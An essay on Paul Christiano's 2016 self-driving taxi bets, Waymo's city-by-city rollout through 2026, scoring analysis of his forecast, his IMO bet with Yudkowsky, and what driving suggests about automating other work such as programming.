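# Paul Christiano's "Self-driving car bets": the 2016 forecast, its outcome and its lessons for AI

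## The 2016 bets and when ten cities were reached

Paul Christiano published the short post "Self-driving car bets" in July 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, forecasting and artificial intelligence. Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2016 he made a series of bets on how soon self-driving taxis would spread across the United States, and he lost them in July 2023. In the post he considered how bad his forecast had been and what the loss implied for forecasts about AI more generally.

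The bets concerned driverless ride-hailing, a taxi service ordered by app whose cars carry passengers with no human driver on board. Journalists usually call the cars robotaxis. An operator rarely opens a whole city at once. It sets a service area, a zone in which every ride has to start and end, and enlarges it over time. It usually limits who can ride as well. People download the app and join a waiting list, and the operator invites them in batches, sometimes for months, before anyone with the app can order a car. Most of the room for disagreement about when the service reached Christiano's threshold of ten cities comes from these two practices, because they make "available in a city" ambiguous.

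### The terms of the bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023 (the ten-city bet). At even odds, where each side stakes the same amount, someone who puts the chance of winning at *p* expects to gain 2*p* − 1 for every dollar staked, so the bet is worth taking only if *p* is above 50%. In April 2016 Christiano put it at 60%, for an expected gain of 20 cents on the dollar. He could probably have got better odds, since the people betting against him mostly thought the event unlikely, but he wanted to put his position on record and find as many takers as he could, not to make money. He made similar bets about a dozen times.

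Christiano bet because he thought that seven years is a long time and that people extrapolate too confidently from what a technology cannot do today. The bets were a test of this general principle, and his reasoning had little to do with the engineering of cars. He found it plausible that the technology would be ready in seven years. The people he talked to in tech companies, universities and the self-driving industry were very skeptical, and he thought they were overconfident. His own confidence then fell to 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and to less than 50% by 2018, when he would no longer have wanted his side of the bet at even odds.

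The terms varied a little between bets. Some required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within a city. Christiano described calculating this by multiplying the fraction of days when the weather lets the cars run by the fraction of commute endpoints inside the service area. His 60% was for the easier version without this requirement, and he had meant something like the 2023 Phoenix service to count under that version.

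### July 2023: one clear city

Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified when the bets came due. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was running a service there that Christiano thought had potentially met the bar in 2022. In San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, were carrying members of the public, but only those admitted from a waiting list. California's utilities regulator had just delayed a vote on whether Waymo could charge for driverless rides there.

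A commenter with access to Cruise thought Christiano was undercounting and listed eight cities. Cruise was operating in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix and had announced Miami and Nashville. The commenter added Houston and Dallas in an edit, and then "probably" Atlanta, based on the company's jobs page. Most of these are doubtful additions to Christiano's count. An announcement does not show that a service is running, and a job advertisement is even weaker evidence. Another commenter pointed out that many Cruise users in San Francisco could ride only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., in half the city. Phoenix already counted because of Waymo. The dispute could not have changed the result, because even all eight cities would have been two short of ten.

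Waymo itself was still well short of ten cities. In August 2023 Waymo (2023) named Austin as its fourth major ride-hailing city, after Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the first public rides in Austin were still some months away.

Another reader asked Christiano whether he would take the same bet again, at 50:50, with a deadline of July 2028. He said yes and gave two medians, the times by which he thought each event had an even chance of happening. His median was 2.5 years for ten of the 50 largest US cities to have a driverless car that the public could hail, and 3.5 years with the commute requirement. Counted from the post, that means about the end of January 2026 and the end of January 2027. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years but changed both within a minute of posting, which he mentioned to show how stable the numbers were. He also warned that he knew nothing about the field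 beyond public announcements.

### From one city to fifteen

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. As a result, Cruise, which accounted for the commenter's eight cities, contributed none of the ten.

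Waymo kept expanding, slowly at first. It dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. A few weeks later, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024) said the new Los Angeles zone covered 80 square miles and described Waymo's rivals as "hobbled." Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025, both through Uber's app, where riders who order an Uber may or may not get a driverless car. Two years after Christiano's post, Waymo was operating in five cities.

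Waymo expanded faster in 2026. On January 22 it admitted its first riders in Miami, inviting them from a waiting list of 10,000 people, according to CBS News's *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida* (2026). It then admitted its first riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on a single day, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride*. Waymo dates that announcement to February 24 and Nashville's first rides to April 7. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on September 1, bringing the total to 14, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Las Vegas became the fifteenth on September 14.

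All of these launches were by invitation. Waymo opened the service to everyone later, on these dates in 2026:

- **April 15:** Miami and Orlando
- **June 25:** Nashville
- **August 4:** Dallas
- **August 20:** Houston
- **October 14:** San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa

The first pair comes from Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026), and the Miami Herald, in *Self-driving Waymo cars hit the highway in Miami*, confirmed that anyone there could now order a car. Waymo posted dated notices for Nashville, Dallas and Houston, and its *From the road* (2026) covers the October group. The wait between first invitations and open service ranged from about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa to nearly eight months in San Antonio, where Waymo had also paused service for a time.

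The dated notices are a better guide than Waymo's summaries. On July 8 Waymo described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could download an app and hail a car, and Quartz (2026) repeated the claim with a list of 11 cities. Three of them (Dallas, Houston and San Antonio) were still admitting riders by invitation that day, which left eight open to everyone.

### Dating the tenth city

Christiano's 2023 forecast was about the 50 largest cities. All the cities on Waymo's list qualify except Orlando and possibly Tampa. Orlando had 307,573 people in the 2020 census, which put it well outside the top 50, although its metropolitan area is among the 25 or so largest in the country. Tampa ranked 52nd in 2020, with 384,959 people, but the Census Bureau's more recent estimates put it just inside the top 50.

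| Rule | Tenth city if Orlando counts | Tenth city among the 50 largest |
|---|---|---|
| First invited riders | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 (Nashville) |
| Open to anyone | August 20, 2026 (Houston) | October 14, 2026 (San Antonio and San Diego, same day) |
| More than half of commutes | Probably not reached by early December 2026 | Probably not reached by early December 2026 |

The right date depends on the forecast. As Christiano reports it, the ten-city bet specified only "US cities," so Orlando counts. If "available" means available to anyone, the bet's condition was met on August 20, 2026, about three years after the deadline. The 2023 forecast counted only the 50 largest cities and required that a member of the public be able to hail a car, so the best date for it is October 14.

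Someone might exclude Austin and Atlanta because a rider there cannot be sure of getting a driverless car. The October 14 date would still hold, because exactly ten cities remain without Austin, Atlanta and Orlando, provided Tampa is counted. Someone might also want to count other operators. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, opened a small driverless service in Las Vegas in September 2025, and it was carrying paying passengers before Waymo arrived, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026). Counting Las Vegas on that basis would make August 20 the date when the tenth large city was reached, though one could object that the Las Vegas Strip, where most of this driving happens, is outside the city limits.

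The commute requirement is much harder to date, because Waymo announces its service areas in square miles, not shares of commutes. But the areas it has announced look too small. Houston's first zone covered roughly 25 square miles, as Axios reported in *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026), in a city of about 640. In September 2026 Waymo was serving 50 of Nashville's roughly 475 square miles. Land area understates coverage, since jobs cluster downtown and operators start where the demand is, but the requirement is still demanding. If the cars can run on 95% of days, about 53% of commute endpoints have to lie inside the zone. If both ends of a commute must be inside, and home and workplace are independent of each other, the zone has to include some 73% of homes and 73% of jobs. The true figure is somewhat lower, because people tend to live near where they work. San Francisco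 very likely meets the requirement. For ten cities to meet it, most of the others would have to as well, including several where service opened only in the fall, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) concedes to critics that the service did not cover the whole city in the places where it ran.

Under the invited-riders rule, the tenth city came about four weeks after Christiano's 2.5-year median, or ten weeks after it if Orlando is excluded. With service open to anyone, the delay was between six and a half and eight and a half months. Those are small misses for a forecast that he revised within a minute of posting it, and outcomes should fall later than the median half the time. The 3.5-year median for the commute version has not yet passed, but he will probably miss that one too, by a margin nobody can estimate well from square miles. Anyone who took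 the other side of the renewed bet, without the commute requirement, would have lost more than 20 months before its July 2028 deadline.

### Christiano's comment in 2026

In spring 2026 a reader from outside the United States asked how the prediction had gone. Christiano replied that Waymo's website listed 11 cities, all among the 50 largest, though Orlando is not in fact one of the 50. He said that in San Francisco the service was an ordinary product that people used because they liked it, and that it could serve most routes in the city. He guessed its market share there at 25%. He had no direct knowledge of the other ten cities and thought at least a few still had waiting lists, which suggests he did not consider invitation-only service enough. His best guess was that the 2.5-year prediction would come true a bit before the three-year mark, and the 3.5-year one a bit early. The first guess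 was off by three weeks if Orlando counts and by eleven if it doesn't.

Overall, he judged that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, and that it was "probably somewhere around my 20th percentile."

The 20th percentile here most naturally refers to a ranking of outcomes by speed, from slow to fast. Deployment went more slowly than in about 80% of the futures Christiano had imagined and faster than in the remaining 20%. He cannot have been ranking arrival dates from early to late, because in April 2016 he put 60% on ten cities by July 2023, which places any later date above the 60th percentile. His numbers fit the speed ranking reasonably well, with 60% by mid-2023 and roughly another 20 points for the three years after that. Deployment was therefore slower than Christiano expected in 2016, but faster than most of the people he had bet against expected.

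### Service at the end of 2026

Waymo was still growing in the fall. In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) compared the addition in size to Tesla's entire robotaxi zone in Houston. Waymo's fleet had passed 4,000 cars by September, 商傳媒 reported, and Nevada had approved up to 8,000 driverless cars from all operators in the county around Las Vegas over the following 12 months.

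Waymo has had less success on freeways. It stopped driving on them in May 2026 after several cars entered sections closed for construction, and it began to return in late July, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On November 5 three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said no injuries or collisions resulted. On November 11 the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety."

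The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had them. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The order doesn't change which cities count, because the bets depended on whether a person could hail a car, not on which roads it used. Even Christiano's commute requirement covers only endpoints and days, not travel time, though few people would choose a long commute on surface streets. Rides on ordinary streets continued in all 15 metropolitan areas, and as of mid-November the DMV had given no timeline for a decision on the freeways.

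## Was 60 per cent a bad forecast?

Losing the ten-city bet does not by itself make 60% a bad forecast, since events with a 60% chance don't happen four times in ten. Christiano judged the number by what he could have known in 2016. With seven more years of experience, he thought he would have said 30 to 40% from the same evidence. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

### Christiano's reasons

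In 2016 Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about self-driving cars and one or two hours on the forecast. Things take longer than people expect, and ten cities is a lot, since a service that worked well in four would still have lost him the bet. He also came to think that he had given the experts too little weight. People who work in a field often know of barriers they can't easily put into words, so their doubts are evidence even when their arguments sound weak.

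If Christiano had forecast 30%, he would still have been more optimistic than most people he talked to. He would have made fewer bets, at better odds, and lost many of them.

His case against 10% is about timing. By 2023 the technology and regulations were mature enough to make deployment possible, so the date of the tenth city depended on things that could easily have gone differently. Better technology would have sped up deployment significantly, and nobody in 2016 could be sure how much progress seven years would bring. The pandemic also seems to have set ride-hailing back badly. Christiano's default guess was that events took about the median course rather than an unlucky one, but he thought so many contingencies called for wide error bars. The later rollout gives this some support, since Waymo needed only eight months to go from five metropolitan areas to ten.

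### Scoring 60% against 10%

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a penalty, which is lowest on average for people who state what they believe. The Brier rule takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Since the answer was "no", the penalty is 0.36 for someone who said 60% and 0.01 for someone who said 10%. But a forecast of 0% would have scored best, so a single outcome is a poor guide to how good a forecast was.

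It is more useful to ask what each forecast would cost on average. If the fair chance on the 2016 evidence was *q*, someone who states *p* has an expected Brier penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Every forecast incurs the term *q*(1 − *q*), so the extra penalty for forecasting *p* instead of *q* is (*p* − *q*)². If *q* is 35%, the middle of Christiano's range, forecasts of 60% and 10% incur the same extra penalty, since (0.60 − 0.35)² = (0.10 − 0.35)² = 0.0625.

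The logarithmic rule penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. The expected extra penalty is *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

| Fair chance | Extra Brier penalty for 60% | Extra Brier penalty for 10% | Extra log penalty for 60% | Extra log penalty for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
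| 20% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 35% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the two forecasts are equally bad if the fair chance was about 31%, so Christiano's comparison is reasonable for the range he gives. But the fair chance is his own estimate, made after the fact. The arithmetic shows that his two judgments are consistent, not that 35% was right. If the fair chance was 20%, then 60% was much the worse of the two forecasts.

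We can roughly check the forecast without starting from Christiano's own number. Suppose that someone in April 2016 had a median forecast of August 2026 for the tenth city, which is when the bet's condition was met. Suppose also that their uncertainty was lognormal, so that the wait was as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. Giving a 10% chance by July 2023 would then mean being about two-thirds sure that the tenth city would come between 2024 and 2030, which is very confident for a service that did not yet exist. A 35% chance implies a two-thirds range from 2020 to about 2042, which is extremely wide. A 20% chance implies a range from 2023 to 2032, and looks at least as sensible as Christiano's 30 to 40%. On this check, 10% was too low, but 60% was too high by more.

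Even-odds bets also penalize a 60% forecast more than the Brier rule does. If the fair chance was 35%, Christiano's side had an expected loss of 30 cents per dollar staked, while someone who put the chance at 10% would have taken the other side and had an expected gain of 30 cents.

### How much to learn from a dozen lost bets

Christiano's dozen or so bets amount to roughly one observation, because all of them depended on the same rollout by the same few companies. If *n* bets have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For 12 bets and a correlation of 0.95, that is 1.05. The versions with the commute requirement added no information, since they had to fail once the easier version had failed.

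Christiano thinks the loss calls for only a small change of mind. His 60% forecast gave "no" a 40% chance, while a skeptic who had said 20% would have given it 80%, so "no" favors the skeptic by 2 to 1. The 20% is illustrative, because Christiano doesn't report exact numbers for the people he bet against. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the skeptic two-thirds of the weight. Even a skeptic who had said 0% would be favored by only 2.5 to 1. A "yes" would have favored Christiano over the 20% skeptic by 3 to 1. The dozen bets shouldn't be treated as independent, which would turn 2 to 1 into 4,096 to 1.

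The answer "no" alone favours a 20% forecast over a 60% forecast by two to one. Phoenix was the only clear case at the deadline, which is worse for the 60% forecast than nine cities would have been. But the total did reach ten cities three years later, which counts against anyone who said 20% because they thought the technology was decades away.

Christiano's general lesson was to trust skeptical priors more. A skeptical prior is a starting assumption, held before looking at the details, that a new technology will take longer than it seems. He thought the lesson applied to AI as well, but called the effect small. But his correction to the car forecast, from 60% to 35%, cuts the odds from 1.5 to about 0.54, nearly a factor of three. The same correction would lower a 30% forecast to 13%.

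He doesn't propose correcting every forecast by that much, and part of the correction may be specific to cars. One commenter suggested that he lost because he knew too little about the field, not because he was naturally too optimistic. If so, the loss is a reason to study the field or defer to the people in it, rather than to lower forecasts in every field. But one lost bet isn't enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

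### Were the experts wildly optimistic?

Christiano says the common memory of the 2010s as a time of wild overoptimism about self-driving cars doesn't match his experience. Almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high a probability for self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023, and the three people who worked on the technology said it seemed crazy. The only evidence he sees for wild optimism is company valuations, vague headlines and "Elon Musk saying things."

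Three people is a tiny sample, and they were answering a demanding question. Someone could think ten cities by 2023 was crazy and still expect a few cities by 2020. So we should also look at what people put on record at the time.

Companies were optimistic in public. In 2016 automakers "from Ford to Delphi" were promising fleets of driverless cars, according to Xconomy's *When Self-Driving Cars Turn Corner, Other Autos Become Irrelevant*. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has kept a chart of such predictions and their dates since 2018. Brooks (2023) reported that by the start of 2023 none had come true, even late. Ford had aimed for 2021, but it and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, executives predicted general availability within a few years, and none of their predictions had come true by 2024.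 Musk, who runs Tesla, promised in early 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis by 2020. Brooks put the actual number at "solidly zero" three years after that deadline.

None of these people attached a probability, and executives have reasons to name an early date whatever they believe, such as the need to attract investors and engineers. Christiano's point about valuations is also good. Brooks cites a Bloomberg figure of $100 billion for the industry's development spending. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, a one-in-ten chance at a business worth more than $1 trillion would justify that spending, so investors could fund it even if they expected to fail.

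Headlines are even harder to interpret. Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* gives a number in its title but qualifies it with "could". The article also quotes a 2017 report in which RethinkX, a think tank, forecast that the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. That is a definite forecast, and "wildly optimistic" is a fair description of it.

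The best evidence against Christiano comes from academics. In 2016 Stanford's AI100 project, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, published a report by a panel of 17 people, most of them AI researchers. "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace," wrote Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, and they thought it might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public. They didn't say how soon. The summary, AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), describes AI as "likely" to transform transportation in a typical North American city toward self-driving vehicles within fifteen years. That is optimistic, but it allows eight more years than Christiano's bet did, so someone could agree with it and still think 60% by 2023 was much too high.

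Brooks, who was on the panel, was far more skeptical in his own predictions. In January 2018 he predicted driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 largest no earlier than 2028. He had two more years of evidence than Christiano had in 2016, and by then Christiano was below 50% himself. The ten-city prediction held up. Brooks also predicted that no service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area of one city. On an ordinary reading, Waymo's San Francisco service seems to do that already. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still lists this prediction as open. He argues that people promised cars that drive themselves, while Waymo has remote workers who can, for example, tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light.

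Surveys are more useful here because they give numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers, whose median date for AI to match human truck drivers was 2027. The question was about trucks rather than taxis, and launching a service in ten cities should take longer than reaching the capability. Both the date and the extra time needed for deployment suggest that these researchers would have put the ten-city bet below 50%, as Christiano says most experts did.

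There are also crowd forecasts from a tournament that Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran between July 2017 and August 2018. Eight of the 17 questions were about autonomous vehicles. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, reports that the crowd leaned optimistic on six of the eight for the first half of the forecasting period. It initially gave a roughly 70% chance that General Motors would test an autonomous car in New York City by April 2018, which didn't happen. It started with about the same probability that one to three companies would hold California permits for driverless testing by July 2018, and none did.

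The crowd then made the opposite mistake about Waymo. Its estimate of the chance of a driverless service "open to the public" before July 2018 started at around 75%, fell to 15% and stayed there until the organizers resolved the question as "yes" in March. They counted a program for selected early riders and allowed a safety operator on board, though not in the driver's seat. Many who said "no" may have been thinking of something closer to Christiano's bet. All of these questions looked ahead a year or less, so the forecasts show some early optimism about next steps but very little about what people expected by 2023.

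On balance, Christiano is right about stated probabilities, though there are few of them. But he goes too far in reducing the optimism to valuations, headlines and Musk. People who remember the hype are right that it existed, since car companies, a think tank and a panel of prominent academics all told the public to expect rapid change.

### A miss in the other direction

Christiano also wrote that he had made quite a lot of predictions about AI over the previous seven years and had missed at a similar rate in both directions, but he didn't list them. One well-documented forecast, which was settled two years after the post, was too pessimistic.

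In November 2021 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, discussed when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six hard problems for high school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance of gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold. Christiano recorded the numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and agreed that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, for giving it twice the probability. He added that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. He also expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI with the economic impact of cheap simulated human experts) by 2040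 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

Yudkowsky won. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that in July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42, and that the contest's coordinators graded the answers. OpenAI announced the same score for a model that failed only on problem 6, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). A prediction market on the question later resolved "yes," with Christiano's confirmation.

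This was a worse miss than the self-driving car forecast. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for an 8% forecast is 2.5 nats if the event happens, while the penalty for a 60% forecast is 0.9 nats if it doesn't. Yudkowsky's 16% gets a penalty of 1.8 nats, so he did better, though he also thought the event was unlikely.

There are some excuses. Christiano had worried that an AI might get gold in a year with easy problems, and a commenter on OpenAI's result noted that 2025 was the first year in 20 with five problems at or below a moderate difficulty rating. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that models already on sale were close to this level. That makes the result less surprising to someone watching in mid-2025, but it doesn't excuse a forecast made in 2021.

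Christiano had given his own explanation before the contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought that people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own domain (he had competed in the IMO), and that a wish to stay consistent had kept his forecast low. But he attributed most of the error to progress in AI mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most.

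Christiano made so many car bets because nearly everyone disagreed with him, and forecasts chosen for disagreement are likely to include a higher proportion of bad ones. Two forecasts are too few to establish a rate of misses in either direction. Christiano wrote that he thought his overall record was quite good, but told readers not to believe that claim.

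## What driving shows about automating other work

Self-driving cars arrived later than Christiano expected, and many people conclude that AI will be slow to take over other jobs too. In *Self-driving car bets* he only partly agreed, because he thought that driving might be as hard for AI as engineering or science, and that most jobs are more forgiving of mistakes. But he accepted that a system can be pretty good and still be far from good enough to use, and he expected this throughout machine learning.

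### Is driving easier than science?

Christiano argued that we don't know whether driving or software engineering is harder for a machine. People sometimes assume that AI should master driving many years earlier, because most adults can drive and very few can do research. But humans evolved to perceive the world and react to it quickly, so driving may seem easy only because we are so good at it.

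This is an application of Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are hard to automate though people find them easy, while some reasoning that people find hard is easy to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily play checkers as well as an adult, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution, which has been refining the senses and movement for a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, reasoning feels hard because we have had little time to evolve the ability.

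This argument could look convenient coming from someone who had just lost a bet on driving, but Christiano said it wasn't an after-the-fact excuse, because the belief that science is clearly hard and perception probably easy had gone out of fashion long before 2016. He is right about the dates, but that only shows the idea was available when he made the bets. If driving might be as hard as science, he already had a reason to forecast less than 60%.

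The paradox has weak support. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it, and that it mostly reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those, the remaining tasks fit the pattern automatically. Object recognition was also a standard example of a hard problem for computers until about 2012, when performance improved sharply. These are good reasons not to use the paradox to predict what AI will do next. But Christiano only needed the weaker claim that difficulty for humans is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, and the essay supports that.

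Christiano was right to doubt that driving would be solved many years before software engineering. By late 2026 AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics and was writing a lot of software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a company that by April 2026 was labeling about 90% of its pull requests (proposed code changes) as written by AI. Waymo, meanwhile, was in 15 metropolitan areas and couldn't use California's freeways.

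It's less clear that driving is harder to automate than coding. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. That was two years before GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, which at the time only suggested code as a programmer typed. Waymo's service covered a small area, though, and AI coding then spread much faster than driverless cars did.

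Much of that difference in speed has little to do with how hard the tasks are. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he thought Waymo had so few cars mainly because they were not yet economical, given the cost of the cars, their maintenance and the investment behind them. Patel pointed out that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car, and Karpathy agreed that software is "a million times easier" than anything physical. Karpathy also mentioned law, insurance and public hostility, such as people disabling Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them. Regulators can halt a taxi service, and people injured by a driverless car are likely to hold the operator responsible because there is no driver to blame.

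Mathematics has almost none of these problems. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can find errors in a proof before anyone relies on it, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A system that fails nine times out of ten can therefore still be very useful in mathematics, although that failure rate would make it unusable for a taxi service.

### Jobs where people can catch mistakes

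Christiano thought some people read too much into one example when they concluded from self-driving cars that reliability is very hard to achieve and will hold back AI in general. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans, because most minutes are easy and the most important part of the job is not messing up in the rare hard ones. A driver also makes a long series of snap judgments with no chance to check them, whereas software engineers can write tests and think carefully about their code. Christiano argued that in many other jobs, exceptional moments matter more for the opportunities they offer than for the risk of mistakes.

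If a system gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on one mile in 1,000. It will then complete a 20-mile demonstration without one 98% of the time, but it will make about 1,000 in a million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If every mistake caused an injury crash, the car would be about 265 times as dangerous as they are. To match them, it would have to drive 99.9996% of miles without a dangerous mistake.

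Now suppose an AI system writes a program in 300 steps and gets 1% of them wrong, which is ten times the car's error rate. Without checking, it has a 5% chance of getting the whole program right. But suppose that tests catch a share *c* of the errors, and that the system redoes each failed step until it passes. The chance that a finished step is wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

If the tests catch 95% of errors, about 0.05% of steps are left with an undetected error, and the chance of a correct program rises to 86%. The system has to redo only about 1% of its steps.

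But tests can't catch every kind of error. If the system misunderstands the customer in one job out of ten and bases its tests on the same misunderstanding, no amount of testing will raise its success rate above 90%. Some jobs also have no quick test. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the example of law, where an AI can't write millions of arguments and immediately learn which ones were good. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about programming than as a claim about all work other than driving.

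Karpathy disagrees with him even about programming. He thinks serious software is like driving, because one mistake can create a security hole that exposes the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that humans make a driving mistake about once every seven years, and that an AI writing code around the clock would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. This is a good objection for software that protects something valuable, since a program can pass all its tests and still have a hole that nobody thought to test for. But Karpathy exempts casual programming, and he accepts that failure may be less serious in many other jobs.

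In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month. Their main estimate is that AI caused an increase of about 1.5 times, but developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

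Developers sometimes undo, or revert, a change that turns out to be bad. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This supports Christiano, since the company didn't have to wait for near-perfect AI before using it for most of its code. But reverts are a crude measure, and He and colleagues warn that they miss many defects and maintenance problems.

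The study is less reassuring about how carefully people check the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do happen. Developers may still run tests on code that nobody reviews. But people may not check work even when they could, especially when the amount of it suddenly doubles.

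### From "pretty good" to "actually good enough"

Christiano considered the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" one of the most important lessons of self-driving cars. He thought it was much bigger than you would guess from academic benchmarks. He had underestimated it for cars, and had made a few similar mistakes about machine learning before he had years of experience in the field. He still thought we should be very unsure how long the gap takes to close.

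Karpathy explains the gap with what he calls a "march of nines". Each added nine of reliability, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and so on, takes about the same amount of work. After a friend at Waymo gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, he thought the technology was very close. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines. At that pace, the car in the example above, with one dangerous mistake per 1,000 miles, would need another four to six years to match human drivers, even though its 20-mile demonstrations would look nearly perfect throughout.

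The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different explanation in a comment on Christiano's post. In his view, people often see one problem as the main obstacle to an application, but once researchers solve it, they find many smaller ones that they must also solve before anyone can use the technology. Waymo's trouble with construction zones on freeways is an example. Barak also saw a huge gap between full autonomy and assistance under human supervision, so he expected AI to work as an increasingly sophisticated assistant well before it could simply replace a human worker.

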